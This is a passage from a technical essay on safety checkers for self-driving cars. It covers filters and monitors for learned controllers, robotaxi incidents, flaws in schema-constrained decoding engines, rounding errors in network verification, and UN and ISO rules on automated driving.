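A program could compare the filter's settings with the vehicle's other engineering files and report any field with two different values. Stolz and colleagues say that this syntactic agreement is not enough, because the other models often specify the filter's assumptions only implicitly. Suppose the brake model of the example car lists a force of 5,250 newtons, the parts list gives a mass of 1,750 kg, and the filter's file contains a deceleration of 3.5 m/s². Each file is valid, and the program would find no conflict because no field appears in two of them. Someone would have to divide the force by the mass to discover that the deceleration should be 3.0 m/s², not 3.5.

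The method translates each model into the set of filter settings it allows. The filter is consistent with the vehicle if its settings belong to all of these sets. When a model changes, software can calculate new settings.

This doesn't work for the network, because none of its weights represents a braking force or a stopping distance. Stolz and colleagues treat the network as a black box and judge it by its behaviour with the filter active. An engineer chooses measures, such as the share of episodes in which the vehicle reaches its goal, and sets a minimum for each. If the network falls short, the engineer can train it further, retrain it from scratch or redesign it, but no calculation guarantees that any of these will succeed.

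Choosing the measures is difficult too. A high rate of intervention by the filter is not a reliable sign of a bad match, because in some settings the filter intervened more while the vehicle did just as well or better. The median reward was more informative, though a network can earn a high reward in ways nobody intended. The team recommends combining several measures. They set no minimum values in their experiment, so they have not yet tested whether this part of the method would flag the right networks.

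### Rules that depend on detection

The filter also depends on what the car's perception software reports. A rule about pedestrians might be:

*For every pedestrian on the list of detected objects, the car can stop before reaching that person.*

If the software misses the only pedestrian, the list is empty and every command satisfies the rule.

Fulton and colleagues built a learning algorithm called FOSSIL that connects images to rules of this kind. It finds the objects that matter for safety by comparing each image with stored pictures of them, then applies a formal rule to their positions. They demonstrated it on the Atari game Road Runner, where the player must avoid a car and a coyote. The network still sees the whole image, so it can learn to collect bird seed without anyone writing a rule for that. But a coyote in a video game is much easier to match to a stored picture than a pedestrian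 on a street, and Fulton and colleagues concede that their method does not make the recognition itself robust.

One property they would like to verify is object permanence, meaning that the software does not treat an object as gone just because it is out of sight. The tools for verifying image networks do not cover properties like this, which concern behavior over time.

Even correct detection can come too late to prevent a collision. On 23 January 2026, a girl ran out from behind a double-parked SUV near her school in Santa Monica, and a Waymo car hit her. *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026) reports that she had minor injuries. According to Waymo, the car detected her as soon as she began to emerge and braked from about 17 mph to under 6 mph.

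The same braking over the same distance would have stopped a car travelling at about 16 mph, since √(17² − 6²) is 15.9. A limit on commands could therefore have helped only before the girl came into view, by making the car pass the SUV slightly more slowly. Such a limit would also slow the car beside every other parked vehicle near a school, though almost none of them would have anyone behind it. The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), which regulates vehicle safety in the United States, is examining how the cars are meant to behave near schools.

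### The Cruise crash in San Francisco

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless Cruise car. The Cruise car braked hard, ran over her and stopped. FreightWaves' *Why Robotaxis Keep Failing While AV Trucks Take the Slow Road* reports that the car did not detect that she was underneath. It then tried to pull over, reached 7 mph and dragged her 20 feet (6 m).

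Cruise recalled the software in 950 vehicles, and its *Equipment Recall Report* (2023) identifies the faulty part as the "Collision Detection Subsystem". NHTSA, in its summary of the case, quotes Cruise's explanation that after some collisions this subsystem could make the car pull out of traffic when it should have stayed still. The fault could occur after a collision with a pedestrian low on the ground in the car's path.

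A fixed range would not have stopped the car, because 7 mph is an ordinary speed for pulling over. A stopping-distance filter could have stopped it only if the woman was still on the list of objects. According to FreightWaves, Carnegie Mellon University researchers found that the software had lost track of her after the impact, a failure of object permanence.

A simpler limit could have blocked the command. After any detected collision, a checker could hold the car at zero speed until a person has looked at the scene. This rule requires only a signal that a collision occurred, regardless of what the car hit. The software had that signal, which triggered the attempt to pull over.

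A car that stays put after every minor bump might block a junction or an ambulance. San Francisco's fire chief had already documented 55 cases that year in which robotaxis interfered with emergency responses. Staying put could also be more dangerous than moving if the car has been hit from behind on a fast road. But the NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 23E-086* states that pulling over after a collision with a person could increase the risk of injury.

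### Waymo and the school buses

In the United States, drivers generally have to stop for a school bus with flashing red lights and an extended stop arm. In autumn 2025, Waymo's cars repeatedly drove past such buses in Austin, Texas, and NHTSA opened an investigation on 17 October.

NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains Waymo's account, describes a conflict between two rules. Waymo's software is designed to yield to school buses and to stay out of the way of priority vehicles, which include school buses. In a release dated 20 August 2025, Waymo changed how the software predicts the intentions of other road users. After that, the software sometimes classified a car that was stopped or stopping for a bus as being in the bus's way, and the car drove on.

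Both rules had been in the software before August, but the change to the prediction software exposed the conflict between them. A change to the brakes can similarly invalidate an unchanged filter. Waymo found the fault in October, updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between 5 and 17 November, and filed the recall in December. The updated software prioritizes staying stopped for the bus over getting out of the way. Waymo knew of 12 traffic citations related to the fault and no collisions.

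A limit on commands could probably have caught these violations. The cars were already yielding to the bus, so the software must have detected the bus. If the software had also detected the bus's signals, a checker placed after the planner could have blocked any command to drive past until the lights were off and the arm was in. A fixed range or a stopping-distance rule would have allowed the command, because the speed was normal and there was no obstacle in the car's path.

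A later case shows how such a checker can fail. The NTSB's preliminary report *Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026) describes how a Waymo car with nobody on board stopped for a school bus in Austin on 12 January 2026. The car sent a remote assistant in Michigan the question "is this a school bus with active signals?" The assistant answered "No", and the car drove past while the stop arms were still out. Five other vehicles also passed the bus.

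A checker that relied on the assistant's answer would have permitted the command. It would have blocked the command only if it treated any school bus as active until the car's own sensors clearly showed otherwise. Under that rule, the car would also wait for parked buses with their lights off whenever the camera's view was poor.

By late January, Austin's school district had recorded 23 violations, according to Blad, and Atlanta's schools had recorded nine since May 2025. At least four of the Austin violations came after the November update, according to CBS News' *NTSB opens investigation into Waymo robotaxis for improperly passing school buses*. Waymo replied that its cars safely handle thousands of school-bus encounters a week and that it was confident they did better than human drivers. It also praised the district's reported success in reducing violations by human drivers from more than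 10,000 a year. Waymo did not say how many times its cars and human drivers each met a stopped bus in Austin, which is needed to compare them.

The remedy is still in dispute. In November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, which is an investigation into whether a recall has fixed the defect. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Claims Journal's *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026).

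NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E026* (2026) describes another Waymo recall, in which a car on a faster road could detect a lane that might be too flooded to drive through and then slow down without stopping. A checker with access to that detection could have kept the car out of the lane, but it would also have stopped the car on a fast road for some puddles that were safe to cross.

### Schema engines that accept invalid messages

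The guarantee of constrained decoding depends on how accurately the engine translates the schema into a grammar.

While developing their own software, Cao, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *DConstrain*, tested how XGrammar, an existing engine, translates schemas into grammars. They gave XGrammar 305 schemas that their software had refused because it could not handle certain combinations of conditions, and XGrammar accepted 298. For 124 of those, they found a complete message that XGrammar's grammar allows but the original schema forbids. A standard validator confirmed all 124 cases, and a second validator confirmed 104.

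Some of these errors are probably harmless. One schema requires a value to match exactly one of five types, including "integer" and "number". Zero matches both, so the schema forbids it, though its writer probably didn't intend that, and XGrammar accepts it. But XGrammar also accepts a zero where another schema requires an object with named fields. A program that expects those fields could crash or fall back on old values.

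The 305 schemas were difficult ones selected from a public collection of 5,754, so 124 out of 305 is not XGrammar's overall error rate. The 124 cases mean that at least 2 percent of the whole collection is affected, and the true share could be higher because the search for counterexamples was limited. The test also did not measure how often a language model would write one of the invalid messages.

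An engineer could use the same kind of condition in the example car's schema, for example to combine the range from −3.5 to +2 m/s² with a rule that a "stop" command must not speed the car up. If the engine dropped the second condition when translating the schema, the model could send "stop" with an acceleration of +2 m/s². An ordinary validator can easily catch this error by checking the finished message against the original schema. This makes the system more cautious only in that it occasionally rejects a message, which then needs a replacement.

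An engine can also be stricter than the schema. JSON Schema allows the fields of a message in any order, but some engines fix the order to keep the grammar small. Cao and colleagues measured the effect on diffusion language models, which fill in many parts of a text at once rather than left to right. One model, DiffusionGemma, made 37 percent of its function calls correctly with a fixed order, 82 percent with any order allowed, and about 76 percent with no constraint. All the constrained messages fitted the schema, so checking validity alone would not have revealed the loss.

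### Rounding errors

Network verification tools often treat arithmetic as exact, but the computer in a car rounds after every operation. A network adds up thousands of products, and processors that add them in different orders may get slightly different totals. In *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error* (2021), Kai Jia and Martin Rinard found inputs for which rounding alone made image classifiers violate a property that a verification tool had proved.

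Rounding errors hardly matter for the example car's acceleration. If rounding changes one command by a millionth of a metre per second squared, the car's stopping point moves by about 3 micrometres.

Rounding matters much more when a network chooses between actions by giving each a score. Suppose that in exact arithmetic, braking scores 0.50000001 and accelerating scores 0.5. The usual 32-bit numbers are about 0.00000006 apart near 0.5, so both scores round to 0.5 and the software may choose to accelerate where the proof has it braking.

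Engineers can guard against rounding errors that change the network's choice by proving that braking scores higher than every other action by more than the largest possible rounding error. They then have to treat near-ties as failures, even if the network would have chosen correctly. Many on-board computers also compress the network by storing its weights as 8-bit numbers, which leaves gaps of about 0.008 between possible values if the weights range from −1 to 1. A proof about the original network does not automatically cover the compressed one, so engineers need a larger margin or a new proof.

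### Checkers that are themselves learned

Some checkers are neural networks too, and Waymo's validation layer may be partly of this kind. A learned checker can recognise dangers for which nobody has written a formula, but it sometimes passes a dangerous command. The probability that such a command reaches the actuators is:

P(the controller errs) × P(the checker misses the error, given that the controller erred)

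The 
controller and the checker may fail in the same situations because both may use the same cameras and similar training data. Suppose the controller issues a dangerous command once in 100,000 times and the checker misses 1 percent of dangerous commands. If the two fail independently, a dangerous command gets through once in 10 million times. But if the controller errs mostly because a pedestrian is hard to see, the checker may miss half of those cases, and a dangerous command gets through once in 200,000 times.

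Only testing can establish the second probability. By the 3/n rule, showing that the checker misses fewer than one dangerous command in 1,000 requires testing it on about 3,000 dangerous commands without a miss. Those commands must come from errors the controller actually makes. After either network is retrained, the engineers need new evidence. They can instead make the checker stricter, but it will then block more good commands. The check on robot instructions, for example, blocked every invalid instruction but also blocked one normal instruction in thirteen.

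### Allowing for weaker brakes

The simplest way to handle an uncertain assumption is to add a safety margin. If the brakes might deliver only 3.0 m/s², the filter can use that value from the start. The table shows the resulting penalty for the example car at 20 m/s.

| Braking the filter assumes | Stopping distance | Distance at which the filter first restricts acceleration |
|---|---|---|
| 3.5 m/s² | 57 m | 73 m |
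| 3.0 m/s² | 67 m | 84 m |
| 2.0 m/s² | 100 m | 121 m |
| 1.0 m/s² | 200 m | 231 m |

A margin for worn brakes adds about 10 m, which most drivers would accept. The last row is roughly the braking that tyres achieve on ice, and a car that allowed for ice all year would be useless in traffic. More generally, Stolz and colleagues note that the bounds have to be tight to keep the filter from becoming too cautious, so they can't cover large changes.

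### Estimating the brakes while driving

A filter can also start with a wide margin and reduce it as the vehicle learns about itself. Feng, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Adaptive Shielding via Parametric Safety Proofs*, illustrate this with a train that has to stop before a given point. The train's actual acceleration a depends on the commanded acceleration u through two unknown numbers:

a = θ·u + φ

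For θ, the filter keeps a lower bound, and for φ an upper bound. If the strongest braking command is B, the braking it can rely on is:

(lower bound on θ) × B − (upper bound on φ)

Suppose the example car starts with a lower bound of 0.8 on θ and an upper bound of 0.3 on φ. It can rely on braking at 0.8 × 3.5 − 0.3 = 2.5 m/s², so it needs 80 m to stop from 20 m/s. It then measures its acceleration under two commands. At u = 0 it speeds up at 0.05 m/s², and at u = −2 it slows at 1.85 m/s². Dividing the difference in acceleration by the difference in command gives θ = 0.95, and the acceleration at u = 0 gives φ = 0.05. After allowing for noise, the bounds might be 0.93 and 0.08. The car can then rely on braking at about 3.2 m/s² and needs 63 m to stop.

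Feng and colleagues prove that the filter is safe for any correct bounds, and that new information never turns a permitted state into a forbidden one. The bounds come from noisy measurements, so the guarantee holds with high probability rather than certainty.

The method still needs assumptions about what can change. In the train example, θ and φ are constants, and the software replaces a bound only when it finds a tighter one. If the brakes fade on a long descent, the old bound stays in place and is wrong. Feng and colleagues also handle a quantity that varies along the track, such as the slope, but the designer has to state how quickly it can vary. The estimate becomes more cautious with every metre travelled since the last measurement.

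The straight-line relation is also a weak point for a car. The car has to brake hard on a wet road to find out how hard it can brake before its tyres slide, because gentle braking does not show where that limit is.

### Monitoring the assumptions

Fulton and colleagues argue that software should check the assumptions behind a safety rule while the system runs. Engineers call this conformance monitoring. At each step, the monitor predicts the next state from the equations and compares this prediction with the measurements.

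With the weak brakes, the example car follows the first command of −2.47 m/s² exactly, because the brakes can still deliver 3.0 m/s². The next command is full braking. Under the monitor's assumptions, the speed should fall by 1.75 m/s in half a second, but it falls by only 1.5 m/s. When this first sign of the fault appears, the car is 41 m from the obstacle and needs 50 m to stop.

A brake test at the start of each trip would reveal the fault in time, but it would jolt the passengers. If the monitor's threshold is a difference of 0.1 m/s, a gust of wind or a slight slope will trigger it, but a threshold of 0.5 m/s is too high to detect the weak brakes in a single step.

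Somebody also has to decide what the car does after an alarm. Fulton and colleagues discuss steering the system back towards the states the model predicts, which works when the errors are small and occasional. They would rather the system worked out why its prediction was wrong, built a better model and derived a new safety rule from it. In exploratory tests on the video game, a version of FOSSIL that learned the effects of its own actions found much better rules than its designers had supplied. A car would need a way to drive or stop safely while it worked out the new rule.

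### Proving the checker correct

Formal proof can remove many errors from the checking software. SPARK can do this for software that checks a fixed range. For a state-dependent rule, engineers can derive the monitor from a controller they have proved safe in differential dynamic logic, as Feng and colleagues do for the train. They then don't have to translate the rule into code by hand.

These proofs do not guarantee that their conditions hold, and they may cover less of the software than they seem to. Cao and colleagues prove that their method blocks exactly the right tokens for a given grammar, but their proof does not cover the translation of the schema into that grammar, which is the step where XGrammar made errors.

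Their own software handles that step more carefully and, as a result, rejects more schemas. With one of the models, it rejected 1,072 of the 5,754 schemas, or 18.6 percent. Most of these used unsupported features, others exceeded its time or memory limits, and nine failed because of programming errors or for reasons the team had not resolved. An engineer whose schema is rejected has to rewrite it more simply, or use an engine that accepts it and check every finished message separately.

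## What approval rules and safety standards ask for

In Europe, Japan and many other places, a carmaker needs an authority's approval before it may sell a new type of car. Many of the technical rules come from the World Forum for Harmonization of Vehicle Regulations, a United Nations body. Engineers also follow voluntary standards, which customers often write into their contracts.

The older UN rules contain numbers much like those in the example car's schema. The newest rules mainly require the manufacturer to argue that the whole vehicle is safe.

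### Limits written as numbers

UN Regulation 79, which covers steering, limits a car's sideways acceleration to 3 m/s² while a lane-keeping system steers under the driver's supervision. It also limits the average sideways jerk over any half-second to 5 m/s³, so the sideways acceleration may change by at most 2.5 m/s² in that time.

A schema can check the 3 m/s² limit only if the command contains a sideways acceleration, but many controllers send a steering angle instead. By simple geometry, a car with 2.8 m between its axles reaches 3 m/s² at a wheel angle of about 4.8° at 36 km/h, but only 1.2° at 72 km/h. The checker therefore needs the car's speed as well as the steering angle.

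The regulation limits the car's motion as well as the command. *Consolidated Revisions and Amendments*, from the vehicle-regulation tracking site GlobalAutoRegs, lists a proposal to specify the filters used in the tests and require sampling of sideways acceleration at least 100 times a second. Such details can affect whether a car's measured acceleration stays under 3 m/s².

For lane changes, the checker needs to know about other cars. A car approaching from behind must not have to brake harder than 3 m/s², starting 0.4 seconds into the manoeuvre, to stay at least one second behind. The smallest permitted gap is:

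S = 0.4 · (v_rear − v) + (v_rear − v)²/(2 · 3) + 1 · v

If the example car is doing 20 m/s and the other car 30 m/s, the gap has to be at least 41 m.

UN Regulation 157 covers automated lane keeping, in which the driver may stop watching the road until the system signals the driver to take over. It has been in force since 22 January 2021 and has 57 parties (UN, 2020). It originally applied at speeds up to 60 km/h, but a series of amendments that the UN dates to 4 January 2023 raised the maximum to 130 km/h.

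Its minimum following distance is the car's speed multiplied by a time gap, according to the copy of the text in the legal database Lexploria. The gap rises from 1 second at 7.2 km/h to 1.6 seconds at 60 km/h, where the minimum distance is 26.7 m. If another car cuts in, the system may restore the distance gradually, without braking harshly except in an emergency. A filter that treated the distance as an absolute limit would often have no permitted command after a cut-in.

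| Rule | Value | What a checker needs |
|---|---|---|
| Sideways acceleration (79) | At most 3 m/s² | The message, plus speed if it contains a steering angle |
| Sideways jerk (79) | At most 5 m/s³ on average | The sideways acceleration half a second earlier |
| Gap for a lane change (79) | Formula above | Speed and distance of the car behind |
| Following distance (157) | 1 to 1.6 seconds, up to 60 km/h | Own speed and distance to the car ahead |
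| Stop when the driver doesn't respond (157) | Normally at most 4 m/s² | The message and the current manoeuvre |
| Ordinary braking (157) | At most 5 m/s² | The message and whether a collision is imminent |

The last limit works differently from the example car's limit of −3.5 m/s². Braking harder than 5 m/s² counts as an emergency manoeuvre. The system must brake this hard, and fully if necessary, when gentler braking would not prevent a collision.

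Regulation 157 even requires braking that the example car's schema forbids. When a slower car cuts in and its sideways movement has been visible for at least 0.72 seconds, the system has to avoid a collision if the time to collision is more than:

v_rel/(2 · 6) + 0.35 seconds

Here v_rel is the difference in speed, 6 is a braking rate in m/s² and 0.35 seconds allows for a delay. If a car doing 24 km/h cuts in front of one doing 60 km/h, v_rel is 10 m/s and the limit is 1.18 seconds, or 11.8 m. A car that can brake at only 3.5 m/s² needs 14.3 m even if it reacts instantly, so the example car would fail this requirement with its fixed range in place.

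The numbers also depend on the type of vehicle. GlobalAutoRegs records a Korean expert's remark that Regulation 157 took its reference braking values from the UN braking rule for passenger cars, and that heavy vehicles should use the values from their own braking rule.

### What the standards ask of a learned function

ISO 26262, whose second edition dates from 2018, covers hazards that arise when electronics or software malfunction. Engineers rate each hazard for severity (up to 3), exposure (up to 4) and controllability (up to 3, for hazards that people can hardly control). In effect, the sum of the ratings determines the Automotive Safety Integrity Level, or ASIL. A sum of 10 gives D, the strictest level; 9 gives C, 8 gives B and 7 gives A. Anything lower needs only ordinary quality management.

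A failure to brake for an obstacle at 72 km/h could score 3 for severity and 4 for exposure. With nobody supervising, controllability scores 3 and the result is ASIL D. If nearly every driver could step in, controllability would score 1 and the result would be ASIL B. These scores formalize why openpilot's limits, which rely on a driver who can step in, do not carry over to a robotaxi.

ASIL D calls for detailed requirements, reviews and tests that exercise the branches and conditions in the code. These methods suit hand-written software, but a neural network performs much the same multiplications for every input, so a single test can execute nearly all of its code while revealing little about what it has learned. The standard recommends but does not require formal verification for software at levels C and D.

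ISO 21448 (2022) covers hazards that come from the limits of a car's intended function or from foreseeable misuse. For example, a network may overlook a pedestrian in unusual clothing while working as designed. The standard classifies situations as known or unknown and as safe or hazardous. The manufacturer has to look for conditions that trigger dangerous behaviour, reduce the known hazards, show with tests that the remaining risk from unknown ones is acceptable, and keep watching for new hazards after the car is on sale. The manufacturer sets and justifies its own acceptance criteria.

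ISO/PAS 8800 (2024) applies both standards to artificial intelligence. Engineers translate the vehicle's safety requirements into requirements on the learned component and its data, such as which kinds of pedestrian the training set has to include. They then have to argue, with evidence, that the trained component meets those requirements. The document describes monitors and redundant components as possible safeguards. It is a publicly available specification, which requires less agreement within ISO than a full international standard.

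UL 4600, a standard from the American organisation UL, covers the safety case for the whole autonomous product. It lists topics the case must address, including training data, sensor failures and maintenance, and requires an independent assessment. It does not set a minimum mileage or prescribe a design, so a company can comply without a separate checker if its safety argument holds up without one.

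### A monitor that carries the requirement

ISO 26262 lets engineers divide a safety requirement between two sufficiently independent components. They can assign an ASIL D requirement entirely to a monitor, so that the learned controller needs only ordinary quality management for that requirement. The monitor must then satisfy the requirement whatever the controller does.

German carmakers have used a similar arrangement for engine control since the 1990s. One program controls the engine, and a simpler one calculates the maximum torque allowed for the accelerator pedal's position and cuts the power if the engine produces more. A separate circuit sends the processor test questions and shuts off the throttle control if an answer is wrong or late.

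Independence means that a fault in the controller cannot spread to the monitor and that no single cause can disable both. If the two share a processor, the controller must not be able to overwrite the monitor's memory or use up its computing time. A shared power supply or clock can stop both if it fails, so a critical monitor may need its own. The controller must also be unable to block the monitor's commands to the brakes.

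The monitor also has to act in time. If the network holds the example car at 20 m/s when the obstacle is 60 m away, full braking must begin within 0.14 seconds to stop the car before it reaches the obstacle. Detecting the error and applying the brakes have to fit into that interval, or the monitor has to intervene earlier.

A monitor for a fixed range can meet these demands fairly easily. A monitor for the stopping rule also needs a measurement of the distance to the obstacle that meets ASIL D and does not come from the camera network that feeds the controller. A separate radar with conventional software would be more independent, but radar also detects road signs and metal covers, and braking for all of them would be dangerous too. The strict requirement now applies to perception instead of the driving network, and perception may be no easier to assure.

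### Run-time assurance in aviation

ASTM F3269 (current version 2021), a standard practice for aircraft, describes an arrangement much like Simplex. Its "complex function", which may be a neural network, is untrusted, but the monitor and the switch to a recovery function must be trusted. Engineers have to show that the switch happens early enough and that the monitor's inputs are reliable.

The aviation authority decides how rigorously the company has to develop the trusted parts, and whether the arrangement is acceptable for a given aircraft.

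The F-16 fighter has a system of this type, in which the untrusted part is the pilot. The system predicts the path of an automatic pull-up, compares it with a digital map of the terrain, and takes over just before a crash becomes unavoidable. It can work because the terrain doesn't move and the aircraft measures its own position accurately. Cars also face hazards that no map can show, such as a child running into the road, so the pattern suits them best for hazards that a simple, separate sensor can detect or that depend only on the car's own motion.

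### The new UN rules on automated driving

On 24 June 2026, the World Forum adopted the same requirements for automated driving systems under two treaties. UN Regulation 185 belongs to the 1958 agreement, under which a car approved in one country can be sold in the others without further checks. Global Technical Regulation 26 belongs to the 1998 agreement, which includes the United States, Canada and China. *UN Regulation and GTR on Automated Driving Systems* (2026), a post on the law firm blog Inside Global Tech, describes global technical regulations as non-binding templates that each country may turn into its own law.

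Regulation 185 is not yet in force. The UN (2026) gave the parties six months to object in its notice of 30 July, and the regulation fails only if more than a fifth of them do. The Korea Herald's *First global rules adopted for self-driving cars* reports 62 parties, so 13 would have to object. The secretary of the responsible working party expects the regulation to enter into force in January 2027.

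The rules cover systems that do all of the driving within their operational design domain, including those that may hand control back to a person. They ask for several kinds of evidence:

- **Safety case.** The manufacturer has to argue, with evidence, that the system poses no unreasonable risk and is at least as safe as a competent and careful human driver.
- **Audit.** Assessors examine the company's safety management, from development to the cars already on the road.
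- **Tests.** The evidence comes from simulation, test tracks and real roads. The manufacturer has to show that its simulations are credible, and the authority can demand demonstrations or further tests.
- **In-service reporting.** The manufacturer monitors its cars, investigates safety-relevant events and reports them to the authorities. The cars have to record the data this requires.

Sidley's *A New Global Milestone for Autonomous Vehicles* (2026) quotes requirements from the draft, including that "the driving behaviour of the ADS shall not cause a collision". If a collision is unavoidable, the system has to try to make it less severe, which Uber's software in Tempe was not designed to do. Sidley, a law firm, found no quantitative performance requirements or mandatory technology in the draft. However, GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) lists an amendment proposed in May that puts a deceleration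 of 4 m/s² into an annex, in connection with the fallback the car uses when it cannot continue.

A proof about a network or a filter can therefore support a safety case, but nothing requires a manufacturer to supply one. At the March session, the working group's Japanese co-chair said the rules rely more on safety management, the safety case and monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to GlobalAutoRegs' *Automated Driving Systems* (2026).

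This means two authorities could reach different conclusions about the same safety case, even though countries under the 1958 agreement have to accept each other's approvals. In a paper for an October meeting, summarised by GlobalAutoRegs, the United Kingdom pointed out that some requirements in Regulation 185 have no matching assessment instructions. Draft guidance may narrow the differences, but one proposal in GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS guidance and interpretation document* would let manufacturers explain how they apply the comparison with a careful driver, and would not presume that any method is better.

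In-service monitoring could become more precise. GlobalAutoRegs also reports that the European Commission tested warning signs on recordings of human driving that included 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes. On a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, the distance to the car ahead scored 0.883 at separating crashes from normal driving, and time to collision scored 0.832. Such measures could show that a software update has made a fleet more dangerous before enough people have been hurt to affect the crash rate noticeably. The Commission still has to test whether these measures work as well for driverless cars.

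### The United States and China

American carmakers certify that their own vehicles meet federal safety standards instead of applying for approval. The standards set requirements for brakes, lights, crash protection and much else. NHTSA's *Technical Translation Research* (2025) examined how 81 of these standards apply to vehicles with automated driving systems. The standards do not regulate the driving itself, and in May 2026 Inside Global Tech reported that there was still no federal safety rule that did.

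A company therefore doesn't need federal approval of its automated driving, whether through a safety case, audit, track test or road test, before putting a compliant car on the road, although states such as California have their own permit systems. Federal control over the driving software comes mostly after something has gone wrong. NHTSA requires companies to report certain crashes, and it can investigate defects and press for recalls, as it did with Cruise and Waymo.

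NHTSA has begun to update its voluntary guidance. Possible chapters include safety management, the safety case and testing. The public can comment until 31 July 2027. The SELF DRIVE Act, introduced in Congress in February 2026, would expand the agency's authority over automated vehicles and replace differing state rules with a federal framework.

The UN text would be awkward to adopt as an American standard because, according to Sidley, federal law requires safety standards to be specific and objective, while a safety case leaves room for judgement. Sidley thinks the United States will almost certainly not copy the text into its regulations.

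China's mandatory national standard will add technical requirements to the global regulation, according to Xinhua's *China co-develops first global technical regulation for automated driving systems* (2026). 王 (2026) reported in *Erste globale Automatisierte-Fahrregelung verabschiedet* that the draft was complete and awaiting approval in June. It includes standardised test scenarios, which a car can pass or fail, so two assessors are more likely to agree. But developers can tune a car to a published test, which makes passing it weaker evidence about other situations.

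### Whether to require a separate checker

Neither the UN rules nor US federal law requires a separate checker between an automated driving system and the brakes. An authority has to decide on a new model before it has a driving record, and proving a low death rate takes hundreds of millions of miles. One reason to require a checker is that an inspector can examine its short program and sensors much sooner.

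Software updates strengthen this argument. The Netherlands has proposed auditing how companies manage their artificial intelligence, partly so that each updated model doesn't need a new approval. An audit shows that a company follows a sound process, but a sound process can still produce a bad network. A checker that is left unchanged enforces the same rule on the updated network.

Japan has asked the UN working group to consider whether end-to-end systems need their own requirements. It is concerned that outsiders cannot see how such systems reach decisions, reliably reproduce their behaviour or trace the cause of an accident. A checker would help investigators because it can record which command it refused, under which rule and with which measurements, though the record does not explain why the network issued the command.

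Regulators already require redundancy in car brakes. A passenger car must keep some braking ability when part of its hydraulic system fails, which in practice means two brake circuits. The comparison with a driving checker is limited, because a second circuit does the same well-understood job as the first, while a checker needs its own view of the road.

Opponents can reply that requiring a separate checker would accomplish nothing unless the law also specifies what it has to check. A checker that only kept acceleration between −3.5 and +2 m/s² would qualify, and the example car would still hit the obstacle. To exclude such a checker, regulators would have to write the driving rules themselves, including the constants. They would then face Wayve's objection that nobody can write rules for every hazard. A badly chosen constant would also cause the same false refusals in every manufacturer's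 cars until somebody amended the law.

A rule that specifies an outcome leaves manufacturers free to find a better way of achieving it. AAMVA (2026), which represents American motor vehicle administrators, supports performance-based requirements over prescriptive ones. In the University of Warwick's *First-ever global rules for automated vehicles announced at UN* (2026), Khastgir, a safety professor, praises the UN rules for being neutral about technology.

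The case for a mandatory checker is strongest for hazards that a simple rule can describe and a separate sensor can detect, such as driving on after a collision. It is much weaker for judging whether a pedestrian is about to step off the kerb, because the checker would need the same abilities as the driving system. For the simple hazards, an authority could ask the manufacturer either to install an independent checker or to justify omitting it with evidence in the safety case. UL 4600 already handles many topics this way.

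Japan's proposal is at an early stage. The plan is to identify the problems with end-to-end systems, then discuss possible requirements, and only then amend the text. The successor working group holds its first session in The Hague from 7 to 11 December 2026. The GlobalAutoRegs copy of the agenda includes the safety-case provisions.
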